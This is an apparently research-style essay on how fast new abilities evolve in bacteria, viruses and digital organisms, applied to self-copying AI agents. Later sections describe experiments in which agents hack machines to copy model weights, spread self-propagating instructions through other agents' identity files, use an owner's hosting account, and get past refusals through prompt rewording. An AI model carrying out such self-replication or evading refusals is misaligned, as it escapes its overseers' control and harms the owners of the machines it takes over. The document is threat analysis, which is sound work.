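The liquid in Lenski's flasks contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, traced this to a recipe from around 1950. Its inventor added citrate because it helped penicillin kill growing bacteria, and later laboratories kept the recipe although they didn't need that effect. *E. coli* can digest citrate but must first bring it into the cell, and it makes the protein for that only when there is no oxygen. Before 2003, biologists had published only one case of an *E. coli* mutant that could live on citrate in air.

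On 25 January 2003, a member of the laboratory noticed that one of the twelve flasks was much cloudier than the rest. Every earlier case had been contamination, so the laboratory discarded the culture and restarted the population from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Less than three weeks later, the flask was cloudy again. This time tests showed that the bacteria grew on citrate alone and that they descended from the original strain, since they carried mutations found only in that population.

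Blount then searched the frozen samples for the first citrate users and found none among the bacteria tested from generation 31,000 or earlier. Citrate users made up about 0.5 per cent of the population at generation 31,500 and about 19 per cent at 32,500, but only about 1 per cent at 33,000. They could barely grow on citrate, and Blount suspects that a rival lineage with a better mutation for using glucose had almost wiped them out. A further mutation then made them much better at growing on citrate, and the population grew several-fold. Blount also tested more than 3,500 bacteria from the other eleven populations, mostly from around generation 41,500, and found no citrate users.

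By generation 31,000, each population had produced every possible single-letter change to its DNA about 70 times on average. Blount considered two explanations for why citrate use still took so long to evolve. It may have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time, or earlier mutations in this population may have made it easier to evolve. Blount could test these explanations using the frozen samples. If the mutation was merely rare, bacteria from generation 5,000 should produce citrate users as often as bacteria from generation 30,000.

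In the first test, Blount started 72 populations from bacteria frozen at twelve points in the successful population's history and transferred them daily for about 3,700 generations, or a year and a half. Four evolved citrate use, all started from bacteria of generation 30,500 or later. The second test used 340 dishes on which citrate was the only food, and produced five more citrate users, all from generation 32,000 or later. In the third, Blount spread about 40 trillion cells over 2,800 dishes and found eight, the earliest from generation 20,000. Blount found no citrate users among the 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor examined in the third test and a follow-up.

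The third test alone was statistically weak, but the combined result of all three is unlikely to be due to chance. The population's history had made citrate use more likely to evolve, but it was still rare. Blount estimated that the prepared bacteria mutated to use citrate at a rate of 6.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell, more than a hundred times lower than the rate for a single-letter change. At that rate, a flask would take about eight years to produce one such mutant. Consistent with this estimate, 26 of the 30 populations restarted with bacteria from generation 30,500 or later failed to evolve citrate use in a year and a half.

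### Competing explanations of the delay

Later work identified the two mutations that matter most. The first duplicated a stretch of DNA, which placed a copy of the citrate transporter gene behind a genetic switch that works when oxygen is present. For each citrate it brings into the cell, this transporter has to export another useful molecule, such as succinate. The bacteria could not use all of the citrate in the flask until the second mutation switched on a pump that recovers the lost succinate.

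It remained unclear what the preparatory mutations had done. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, inserted a switched-on copy of the transporter gene into bacteria from many points in the population's history and measured its effect on their fitness. They expected the gene to be useless in the early bacteria and valuable in later ones. In the bacteria that first evolved citrate use, it raised fitness by about 2 per cent. It also seemed to raise the original ancestor's fitness by about 1 per cent, though that is close to the smallest difference such tests can detect. It was harmful in 11 of the 23 other strains from before citrate use evolved, and in five of these it cut fitness by more than 20 per cent because the bacteria took much longer to start growing.

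Leon and colleagues conclude that the first step towards citrate use was available from the start, but that competition blocked it. According to the fitness curve, the average population early in the experiment gained 1 per cent in fitness in about 20 generations, so a mutant with a 1 per cent advantage would have fallen behind almost at once. At generation 31,000, the same gain took about 3,400 generations, which gave a weak citrate user time to acquire the second mutation before fitter rivals displaced it. In between, the population went through a period when the transporter would have made many of its members less fit, and the lineage had to leave that state.

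*E. coli* cells that grow quickly on glucose release acetate, which other cells can feed on. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* links the preparation to this acetate. On this account, adapting to acetate changed the cells' metabolism so that access to citrate became slightly beneficial instead of harmful. This is slightly at odds with the small benefit that Leon and colleagues measured in the ancestor, but their measurement was barely distinguishable from zero. In both accounts, the weak citrate users survived because stronger competitors had become rare.

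In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) reject the idea that citrate use needed a particular history. They gave K-12, another common laboratory strain of *E. coli*, citrate as its only source of carbon, and citrate users appeared after 12 to 100 generations. When they followed Lenski's routine, with glucose and citrate together, but transferred the bacteria weekly instead of daily, citrate users appeared within one or two weeks in several independent experiments. They argue that the extra days without glucose gave bacteria with additional copies of the transporter gene time to multiply. Under daily transfers, selection favours such bacteria for part of each day and works against them for the rest.

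Minnich and Hovde also point out that Lenski's strain has a broken sensor, so it cannot switch on the pump that recovers succinate. K-12 can, so it needs only one mutation to live on citrate, while Lenski's strain needs two. They think that all twelve flasks would probably have evolved citrate use rapidly if Lenski had started with K-12.

This probably explains much of the delay. It does not explain why bacteria from generation 31,000 evolved citrate use more readily than bacteria from generation 10,000, since both were the same strain and were tested the same way. Minnich and Hovde's main calculation is also doubtful. They put the chance of both mutations at about one in 10¹⁴ and note that 33,000 generations involved about 10¹⁴ cells, so they conclude that no special history was needed. But at 500 million cells a day, a flask produces only about 2.5 × 10¹² cells in that time. The two mutations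 also did not have to occur in the same cell at once, because weak citrate users were already in the population some 1,500 generations before the strong ones took over.

The dispute matters a good deal for the question of speed, although Taylor, in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, called it more a matter of semantics than of science. Depending on the strain and the routine, the ability to use citrate took either two weeks or 15 years to evolve. The mutations that produced it were of the same general kind in both cases. The large differences were in how much a slight ability to use citrate helped its carrier and in how many further mutations the ancestor needed.

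The ability to grow on citrate was also far from perfect when it first evolved. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* describes bacteria with this ability that evolved for another 2,500 generations, about a year, in liquid with no glucose. They adapted quickly, but many cells still died, and the species' metabolism seemed poorly suited to living on citrate alone.

### A virus that found a second way in

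Phage lambda, a virus that infects *E. coli*, attaches to a protein on the bacterium's surface called LamB. Justin Meyer and colleagues grew the virus together with its host in 96 flasks and transferred a hundredth of each culture to fresh liquid every day for 20 days. In 24 of the flasks, the virus evolved to enter through a different surface protein, OmpF, which nobody had seen it do in decades of intensive work on lambda. This took between 9 and 18 days, and 12 on average.

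The speed is surprising because the new ability requires four mutations in the gene for the tail tip. Burmeister, Lenski and Meyer (2016) point out in *Host coevolution alters the adaptive landscape of a virus* that none of the viruses with only three of the four could infect through OmpF at all. This looks like a much harder problem than citrate. If the first three mutations had been useless, the virus would have had to accumulate them without help from selection, which is what makes two-step adaptations so slow.

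*Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes* (Gupta, Zaman and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a flask contained about 6.3 billion virus particles, that the experiment lasted about 960 virus generations, and that lambda makes 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ errors per letter of DNA each time it copies itself. That error rate is almost 900 times the rate in *E. coli*. Such a population produces every possible one-letter mutation many times in each generation. But the chance that one copy acquires all four required mutations at once is less than one in 10²⁸, so even a population this large is very unlikely to produce them together.

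The mutations arose one at a time and spread because they improved the virus's binding to LamB, the protein it already used. Burmeister and colleagues took a virus from each of six successful populations, four days before that population could use OmpF. All six attached to the original host much faster than the ancestral virus did. Meanwhile, bacterial mutants that made less LamB, and so were harder to infect, had almost taken over every flask by day 8. Better binding helped even more on these resistant bacteria, and selection for four of the six intermediate viruses became stronger.

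One of the other two viruses had the larger advantage on the original host, which left the role of the bacteria uncertain. Gupta and colleagues therefore measured the fitness of 580 lambda variants on the original host and 131 on a resistant one. Many mutations affected fitness differently on the two hosts. In computer simulations based on these measurements, the virus gained access to OmpF more often when the host changed from the original to the resistant type partway through than when the host stayed the same.

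The researchers also reconstructed what happened in one of the 96 flasks. The first mutation in the successful lineage helped the virus on the original bacteria but harmed it on resistant ones. The second had the opposite effects, so the virus had to meet the original bacteria first and the resistant ones later. The virus helped resistant bacteria to spread, because resistance gave the bacteria a clear advantage only after the virus had become better at infecting them.

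Finally, Gupta and colleagues reran the experiment with 12 flasks that started with the original bacteria and 12 that started with resistant ones. The virus evolved the new ability in three of the flasks with the original bacteria and in none of the others. This result is weak by itself, because if the starting bacteria made no difference, all three successes would still fall in the first group about one time in nine. But it agrees with the competitions and the simulations.

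Lenski's bacteria, by contrast, lived alone in a constant environment, and the citrate in the flask gave no advantage to those with only the early mutations needed to use it. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent of the evolving host would be a security team that keeps closing routes the agents use to copy themselves. Each new defence could make copying harder while increasing the benefit of partial solutions. The lambda experiments show that such changing defences can make a new ability appear sooner, but that a strong defence at the outset may prevent it.

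### Does fast improvement predict a new ability?

In Lenski's experiment, rapid improvement did not reliably lead to a new ability. All twelve populations improved quickly in the first weeks, along similar curves, but only one has evolved the ability to use citrate. Nothing set that population apart beforehand. Its mutation rate was ordinary, while four of the others had evolved much higher rates by generation 20,000 and never gained the ability. By the time citrate use appeared, fitness was rising at less than a hundredth of its original speed. If Leon and colleagues are right, rapid improvement even delayed the innovation, because fitter lineages outcompeted mutants whose advantage was small at first.

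Phage lambda evolved its new ability on the same timescale as ordinary improvements because every step towards it improved something the virus already did. Other abilities may not have such a path, and we can learn little about this from past gains. If a population of agents became 13 per cent better at copying themselves in a month, we would know how fast they were improving. To judge when they might evolve the ability to spread to a new kind of machine, we would also need to know whether a partial solution would help them copy themselves.

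The waiting times in these experiments are misleading because they come from the populations that succeeded. The successful flask took about 13 years to evolve citrate use. But Minnich and Hovde noted in 2025 that no other flask had followed, and by then the experiment had passed 80,000 generations. The twelve populations had together spent more than 900,000 generations without citrate use and produced one success. If the chance had been equal in every flask and every generation, the average wait for one flask would be about 375 years. The experiments with thawed bacteria show that the chance was not equal, and one event is a poor basis for an average, so the true figure could easily be several times lower or far higher. Still, 375 years is a fairer estimate than 13 of how long a new flask would take.

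The same correction applies to the virus. The 24 successful populations took 12 days on average, but another 72 had not succeeded when the experiment ended on day 20. Including their time gives one success for every 72 days of evolution.

The best-known experiments are also a biased sample. Burmeister and colleagues explain that innovations are hard to study because they are rare, and that an ability that evolves repeatedly is ideal for research. Biologists therefore know most about the abilities that evolve easily enough to reappear in many flasks. A culture in which nothing new happens for a year seldom leads to a paper, and no one keeps a list of the abilities that microbes could have used but did not evolve. We know from the published cases that a new ability can arise within two weeks in a population of billions, but we can't infer from them what share of useful abilities would arise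 that fast.

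## How fast do self-copying computer programs evolve?

Lenski's bacteria take about 3.6 hours per generation, and researchers must sequence frozen samples to find most of the mutations. Digital organisms are programs, so they can reproduce in seconds, and the computer can record every mutation. Researchers can also change one rule, such as the mutation rate or the benefit of a new ability, and repeat the experiment fifty times.

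### How Avida works

Avida is a virtual machine built for such experiments. Each organism is a list of instructions, drawn from 26 possible ones, that a simulated processor runs in order. One of the 26 copies a single instruction into the organism's future offspring, so an organism has to run it once for every line of its program before it can divide. Each time it runs, there is a small, fixed chance that it writes a random instruction instead of the right one. The finished offspring goes into its parent's cell on a grid or a neighbouring one and replaces any organism already there, which keeps the population constant.

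Organisms compete for processor time. Each one can read strings of 32 ones and zeros and write out a result. If the result is the correct output of a rewarded logic function, the organism's program runs faster and makes more copies per hour. The researchers choose which functions to reward, as a breeder chooses traits, but they don't pick the parents, and an organism that solves a problem still has to copy itself.

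### Evolving the hardest function

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied how Avida populations evolve EQU ("equals"), the hardest of nine rewarded functions. EQU compares two strings of bits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's only logic instruction is NAND, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NANDs, plus other instructions to move the numbers around, and the shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions. The two easiest functions doubled a program's speed, and the reward doubled again with each further NAND a function needed, up to a 32-fold increase for EQU.

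Each population started with 3,600 identical organisms of 50 instructions. Fifteen of the instructions copied the organism and the other 35 did nothing. Each instruction had a 0.25 per cent chance of being miscopied, and each copy also had a 5 per cent chance of gaining an instruction and a 5 per cent chance of losing one, so copies of the ancestor carried 0.225 mutations on average. No single mutation could give the ancestor even the easiest function. The runs lasted 15,873 generations, where a generation is the time the ancestor took to reproduce.

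EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. The chance of it evolving must have been close to zero at the start, because in each of those 23, the parent of the first organism with EQU could already perform at least four simpler functions. If the chance had been the same in every generation, 23 successes in 50 populations would imply an average wait of about 26,000 generations.

In principle, 16 mutations could have turned the ancestor into an organism that performed EQU. The actual lineages took between 51 and 721 steps, counting each birth at which an offspring differed from its parent. The final step was a single mutation in 19 populations and two at once in the other four, but it depended on a lot of code that was already there. In the median case, EQU needed 28 instructions, and replacing any one of them with a blank destroyed it.

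In one lineage traced in detail, EQU appeared at step 111, after about 4,400 generations. Of the 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 were harmful. The step just before EQU broke the organism's NAND function and cut its fitness by more than half, and only two organisms ever had that version. But reversing this mutation in the first organism with EQU also removed EQU. The lineage had therefore crossed a deep fitness valley, and it survived only because the mutation that produced EQU followed almost at once. In three of the 23 populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier.

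To test how much the simpler functions mattered, the researchers stopped rewarding one or two of them at a time, in 36 combinations with ten populations each. EQU evolved at least once under every combination and in 124 of the 360 populations overall (34 per cent, compared with 46 per cent when every function was rewarded). When only EQU was rewarded, it evolved in none of 50 populations, even though they reproduced faster and tried more different programs (21.5 million each on average, compared with 12.2 million). With no successes in 50 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent per run. Even so, the contrast resembles the one between phage lambda, which gained from every step, and the citrate-eating bacteria.

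### Hours of computing and very large rewards

A generation in Avida typically takes only a few seconds, according to *The Roles of Standing Genetic Variation and Evolutionary History* (O'Donnell, Parigi and colleagues, 2014), which used Avida to study predators and prey. At five seconds per generation, a full run of the 2003 experiment would take 22 hours, and the 4,400 generations before EQU in the detailed case would take six hours. *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) gives the time for the 2003 result as a few days, and Adami also worked on the 2003 paper. Lenski's bacteria would need more than six years to go through as many generations as a full run.

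Generations are this short because the programs have so little to copy. The ancestor reproduces in 189 processor steps, and a run executes only about 11 billion instructions across the whole population. An AI agent has far more to copy, so these times in seconds do not apply to agents, though the number of generations might.

Short generations are also only part of the explanation, because EQU took fewer generations than citrate use in a much smaller population:

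| | *E. coli* and citrate | Avida and EQU |
|---|---|---|
| Population size | 5 million to 500 million | 3,600 |
| Mutations per copy | 0.0004 | about 0.2 |
| Generation time | 3.6 hours | a few seconds |
| Reproduction rate with the new ability, at first | about 1.02 times the parent's | up to 32 times the parent's |
| Populations that succeeded | 1 of 12 in 80,000 generations | 23 of 50 in 16,000 generations |

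An Avida run produces roughly 57 million copies, fewer than one flask of bacteria produces in a day. But the Avida programs mutate about 550 times as often as the bacteria, and a new ability gives them a far larger reproductive advantage.

Nelson and Sanford (2011), in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, tested how much the size of the rewards matters. Without rewards, random mutation produced an average of 6.4 of the nine functions at some point in 10,000 generations, but never EQU. When all nine functions were given the same benefit, a 25 per cent increase in fitness, an average of 5.8 spread to at least half the population. When the benefit was 7.5 per cent or less, none did.

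Sanford is a long-standing critic of evolutionary theory, and the paper uses this result to question how well Avida represents biology. The likely cause is the mutation rate, which was 0.85 per copy in these runs. If a function depends on ten instructions, about 8 per cent of copies lose it, and a 7.5 per cent advantage cannot make up for that. This is an example of the error threshold. Bacteria mutate about 2,000 times less often, so they can build on much smaller advantages. The result still limits what we can learn from Avida about the speed of evolution, because the 2003 experiment measured how long it takes to evolve abilities that at least double an organism's rate of reproduction, and few changes to an AI agent would help it that much.

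### Parasites in Tierra

In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a system in which self-copying programs shared one stretch of memory. It had no rewards for solving problems, and selection favoured programs that left more copies. Ray thought that programs without a set goal would evolve ways to exploit one another that no designer would think of.

The ancestor program in Tierra had 80 instructions. A single changed bit could make it treat a point in the middle of its code as the end, so that its offspring had only 45 instructions and lacked the code for copying. But programs could run instructions in their neighbours' memory, and the short programs used their neighbours' copying code. These parasites had less to copy than their hosts, so they reproduced faster. They appeared early in Ray's runs because one mutation was enough to create them.

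Next came hyper-parasites that took over the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves. Some of their descendants could reproduce only in groups, by passing control of the processor from one program to the next. Finally, cheats evolved that inserted themselves between the cooperating programs and took control of the processor as it was being passed. "They kept coming up with ways to exploit each other," Ray told Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg think parasites are probably inevitable in any evolving system of replicators.

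A parasite in Tierra evolved a new way to reproduce by losing code, which is much quicker than assembling the 28 instructions of a typical EQU. AI agents that can call each other's tools or spend from shared accounts would have similar opportunities. An agent that lost its own copying code but could trigger another agent's would be smaller and need fewer resources to copy, and the change might take only one edit.

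### Selection against mutation

Most digital organisms mutate much more than bacteria, and this helps them find new functions. However, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, found that selection in Avida favoured low mutation rates. They kept genomes at 100 instructions, rewarded 77 logic functions and let populations of 3,600 evolve for about 15,000 generations. They tested 15 fixed mutation rates, from one mutation in 100,000 copies to ten per copy. The populations with about 4.6 mutations per copy became the fittest, even though fewer than one copy in a hundred is exact at that rate.

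Clune and colleagues then let the mutation rate vary slightly from parent to offspring, so that selection could act on it. Some populations started at ten mutations per copy and others at 0.001. Both groups ended far below the best rate, 4.6, although those that started high passed through it on the way down. A typical population held at 4.6 became hundreds of trillions of times as fit as its ancestor, whereas populations with evolving rates became about 40,000 times as fit if they started high and 17 times as fit if they started low.

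Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and they reduce a lineage's fitness in every generation, while a useful mutation may take hundreds of generations to appear. In the first 50 generations, the populations with the lowest mutation rate were the fittest. In direct competition, organisms that never mutated drove otherwise identical ones with 4.6 mutations per copy to extinction within 40 generations in all 50 runs, leaving populations that could no longer adapt.

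Fitness valleys make this problem much worse. In a simplified version of Avida, mutation rates evolved to nearly the best value when there were no valleys or only narrow ones, but fell to a small fraction of that value when the valleys were wide. The decline also reinforces itself, because a population that mutates less takes longer to cross a valley, which gives lineages with even lower rates more time to take over.

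Selection could also favor copying agents that change less. Lineages that check their files carefully and rarely edit themselves would leave more working copies at first, and as they took over, the population would become less able to produce anything new. Sprouffske's fast-mutating bacteria also evolved lower mutation rates. Selection could not lower the agents' rate of change if someone else controlled it, such as a developer whose system rewrites every agent's tools once a day. Selection for a lower rate would also be weaker if agents tested each edit before copying it, since harmful edits would then do little damage.

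### Self-copying from random code

A person wrote the first self-copying program in both Avida and Tierra. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started from random bytes instead. Their 524,288 programs are each 32 bytes long and run on a simulated Z80, a simple processor from the 1970s. In each round, every program has a one-in-64 chance of having one of its bytes replaced with a random value. The computer then joins programs in pairs, runs each pair as one 64-byte program and splits it again. A program reproduces only if its own code copies it over its partner.

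The programs are divided into 32 groups, each with a different polynomial to calculate, such as n² + n. A paired program that gives the right answer for three test inputs interacts with its partner at least 70 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for other programs. Solving the problem therefore gives a program more chances to copy itself but does not automatically copy it.

Self-copying and problem-solving evolved together over a million rounds, which involve about 8 billion random changes. The first successful copiers filled their whole length with pairs of instructions, each pair moving two bytes. This left no room for arithmetic, so the number of solved problems fell as these copiers spread. They were then replaced by a more compact copier, which used a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory and needed as few as four bytes. It also survived mutations better,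 so it took over even when there were no problems to solve, though it did so faster when there were. When the researchers disabled the instruction, the programs evolved a longer copying loop that did the same job. That change happened reliably only when there were problems to solve. Without them, it was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

As with EQU, the harder problems depended on easier ones. Groups with no contact solved only linear polynomials. When 5 per cent of partners came from anywhere in the population, solutions could move between groups, and programs evolved to calculate quadratic and cubic polynomials. Neither giving all 524,288 programs the same problem nor giving partial credit for numerically close answers made up for the lack of easier problems. Graded rewards therefore do not always speed up evolution. A program whose answers are nearly right may need completely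 different code to get them exactly right, while one that calculates n² + n may need only a few changes to calculate 2n² + n.

In a comparison version, the system copied the programs for them, without errors. Populations in this version solved more of the hard problems, because all 32 bytes were free for arithmetic and no mutation could break the copying. Similarly, an AI agent that copies itself by calling a reliable cloud service can change everything else about itself without risking its ability to reproduce.

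Evolution may play little part in producing the first self-copier. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) studied a similar system with 64-byte programs in a much simpler language. Earlier work had argued that interactions between programs were an effective way to find self-copiers. With interactions, the first one appeared after about 5 million programs on average, compared with 29 million when programs were drawn completely at random. But random drawing took only 94,000 if about half of the bytes were working instructions or a number that helped to line up the copy. Interactions were still necessary for the next stage, because a self-copier cannot take over a population of programs that never meet. The wait for the first self-copier depended mainly on how common self-copiers were among the programs tried, which varied about 300-fold with the choice of language and mix of bytes.

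### Why ordinary software seldom evolves

Digital organisms are written in languages that tolerate random changes. In Avida, a jump instruction goes to a matching pattern of instructions rather than a line number, so it still reaches its target after an insertion shifts the code. Iliopoulos and colleagues put the chance that a mutated program in such languages still works at several per cent to several tens of per cent. The machine code of ordinary PCs tolerates changes in only a fraction of one per cent of its length. The same researchers report that evolution works best when 10 to 40 per cent of mutations are neutral, because a lineage can then collect harmless changes until one becomes useful.

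Ordinary programs lack the other advantages too. Computers copy them almost perfectly, and a program that improves by accident seldom gets copied more as a result. Viruses are an exception to the second point, since a virus that spreads better makes more copies of itself. Macro viruses, small programs that spread through Microsoft Word documents in the 1990s, were an exception to all these points. Word sometimes corrupted macros as they spread, so some copies differed from the original.

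Many corrupted macro viruses still worked. In *Mushy Mutating Macros*, the antivirus researcher Chess counts more than 70 variants of one virus, NPAD, and attributes virtually all of them to simple corruption. About half of NPAD's 100 lines rarely ran, so damage there did not stop it from spreading. According to Bontchev's *Macro Virus Identification Problems*, many of these viruses also contained a command to ignore errors and continue from the next usable line. Their writers had pasted the copying code into several macros, probably out of laziness, so if one copy was damaged, others remained. According to Iliopoulos and colleagues, an error in Word produced thousands of variants.

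Macro viruses therefore had the source of mutations that Boudry and Friederich find missing in most computer viruses. They also exchanged code. A virus that copied its macros by name could pick up an unrelated macro with the same name as one of its own and carry it to the next computer. Some variants of a virus called Showoff contained a macro from another virus, Rapi.

Yet the best-documented changes were losses. A bug made Rapi leave some of its macros behind when a user saved a document in a particular way. After two rounds of losses, it settled into a smaller form that still spread. Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2015), a reprint of a 1999 article, notes that other viruses lost too much and stopped replicating. The DZT virus had two macros, and some antivirus programs created a new variant by removing only one of them. Chess points out that such a loss could help the virus if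 antivirus programs recognised only the missing macro. That would be natural selection, but it would not give the virus a new ability.

Iliopoulos and colleagues found that, by 2011, malware that evolved new functions by itself had yet to appear, apart from some failed attempts. They thought it possible, partly because computer viruses could go through as many generations in a few weeks as the *E. coli* did before they evolved citrate use, which would require about one generation a minute. Macro viruses were much slower, since they spread only when somebody used an infected document. The bigger obstacles were probably that random corruption could damage or delete a line of a macro but would almost never write a new one that worked, and that no series of small rewards led to a new ability. People could also write new viruses whenever they liked, and Chess expected those to matter far more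 than any that evolved.

An AI agent's compiled code breaks as easily as any other program's, but its prompts and notes are ordinary sentences, which a language model can usually follow even with a word missing or misspelt. More random errors would therefore survive in the prompts and notes, as they did in macros. But a random error is very unlikely to add a helpful sentence to a prompt, so agents that relied on copying errors would probably produce many variants and few new abilities, as the macro viruses did.

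## How often could AI agents copy themselves, and how many could there be?

To copy itself, an AI agent may have to copy anything from a few pages of text to more than a hundred gigabytes of weights. Some AI lineages get a new generation only when a company trains another model. The generation time and the possible number of agents depend on how a lineage reproduces.

### Copying instruction files

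Many agents use a model that runs only on its provider's computers. OpenClaw, a free program for running personal agents, sends requests to such a model, and a few text files hold everything that makes one OpenClaw agent different from another. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, estimates that these files total about 50 kilobytes and take about a second to upload. To copy itself, the agent must also rent a server, install OpenClaw on it and start the program. In the post's example, an agent does this while its owner sleeps, using the owner's account with a hosting company. These steps are routine for current models, so a generation could take minutes.

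Money is a tighter limit than time, because somebody has to pay for the server and for every request to the model. Some hosts offer free servers, and an owner may have given the agent a credit card number, but in the long run the copies would need an income. The post lists agents that have tried prediction markets, gig work and launching cryptocurrency tokens, mostly with little success.

Instructions can also spread to agents that are already running at someone else's expense. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works by having an agent that carried self-spreading instructions meet a fresh agent. Each agent had ten turns to act and exchange messages. The researchers then wiped the conversation, so the instructions survived only if the fresh agent had saved them in its files. Each new carrier then met other fresh agents.

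Whether a new carrier passed the instructions on depended mostly on where it had saved them. OpenClaw-style agents have an identity file, which the software shows to the model at the start of every session. Carriers that saved the instructions in that file passed them on in 55 per cent of encounters, compared with 17 per cent for carriers that saved them elsewhere. When the latter failed to pass them on, it was usually because they never mentioned them. Since 88 per cent of carriers used the identity file, the average was about 50 per cent, so the instructions would keep spreading if each carrier met more than two fresh agents.

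When agents passed on an instruction in their own words, its content often drifted over ten encounters, although it kept spreading just as well. The content was more stable when the message included a request to copy it word for word.

The spread was also easy to stop. Carriers with other work often turned to their project files and never mentioned the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected them outright, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. One paragraph warning agents about self-spreading ideas stopped all transmission. None of the more than 150 new versions then tested against agents with the warning spread beyond a single agent.

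Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched about 700,000 posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found several attempts to spread instructions but no clear case of agents passing them on repeatedly. In the most prominent attempt, seven accounts that posted in sync wrote most of the messages. A few other agents joined in but stopped soon after the seven did. The best-documented lineage on Moltbook ended after one step, although a generation in the laboratory can be as short as one conversation.

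### Moving the weights

An agent that copies its model along with itself no longer depends on a provider. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, an American security laboratory, told agents to break into another machine, install a model there with its instructions and supporting code, and start it. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B, an Alibaba model that anyone can download, spread from a server in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India. It made the three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first prompt. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* gives the average as about 50 minutes per successful copy. Copying took between 30 and 60 minutes across the experiments.

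Transferring the files takes up part of that time. The largest model in the tests has about 119 gigabytes of weights, which would take 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second, or 26 hours over a home connection that uploads at 10 megabits per second.

Most attempts failed, except those by the strongest model:

| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Working copies, excluding refusals | Working copies, all runs |
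|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | its own | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 |

The researchers left out refusals because they wanted to measure ability. But an agent that refuses to copy itself leaves no offspring, so the last column is closer to reproductive success. Refusals were inconsistent, and different prompt wording could avoid them, so selection could act on that wording.

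Claude and GPT agents have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen's. Their copies would therefore be Qwen agents, which copy themselves less reliably. In Palisade's public simulator, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, equivalent to doubling every 53 minutes. But the simulator assumes that every copy is as capable as its parent and that the supply of machines is unlimited, and Palisade presents the figure as an upper limit. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 per cent of attacks on a second machine and 6 per cent of attacks on a third, excluding refusals.

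The test machines were also easy targets. Air and colleagues planted one simple weakness in each, left out the usual defences, supplied suitable graphics processors and told the agent which machine to attack. They did not test whether the agents could find vulnerable machines with such processors, which they think is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, notes that real networks often have monitoring and tools that block attacks.

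Outside experts were similarly cautious. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security specialists expected moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network to create a lot of suspicious traffic. Jeff Watkins, an AI executive at a consultancy, thought a model as large as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly spread this way, and worried more about criminals using agents to speed up ordinary attacks. O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, pointed out that malware has copied itself for decades, but knew of nobody who had yet released self-copying malware in the wild that included a language model.

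These comments date from May 2026, and the success rates behind them are changing quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts, and the version released nine months later succeeded in 81 per cent. Transfer times will probably change less, because they depend on file size and network speed. Agents that can copy themselves also may not try to. According to Air and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations by December 2025.

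### Training a successor

A model can also reproduce by training another one, for example on text it has written or selected. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Training a model with 27 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations. Eight A100s, a common type of AI processor, would need nearly two days to do this at 40 per cent of their top speed. Training the model from scratch on ten trillion tokens would take the same eight processors about 50 years, while 8,000 of them would need just under three weeks. A generation could thus last from hours to months, depending on how much training the new model needs and how many processors are available.

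When a company replaces a released model with its successor, the generation time is the gap between releases. Palisade tested versions of Claude Opus from May 2025, November 2025 and February 2026, and versions of GPT-5 from August 2025, November 2025 and March 2026. The gaps range from three to six months and average four. The true gaps may be slightly shorter, since Palisade may not have tested every release. Three generations a year is slow compared with the other kinds of copying, but a company can move all its customers to a new version at once, so a change can reach all of them in a single generation.

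### Why the average generation takes longer

Generation time can be longer than the 50 minutes a successful copy takes, because attempts often fail. Qwen3.6-27B produced working copies in 16 of 59 runs. If every attempt took 50 minutes and the agent kept trying, the average wait for a copy would be about three hours. Even this estimate assumes that the agent always has another suitable machine to try and that failed attempts don't alert anyone.

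Many agents would also spend most of their time idle or on tasks other than copying themselves. An agent that runs once a day to sort its owner's email cannot have a generation time of less than a day. If nine in ten copies reproduce after an hour and the tenth after 30 days, the average generation time is about three days. While machines are plentiful, this average understates how fast the population grows, because the descendants of the faster copies soon outnumber the rest.

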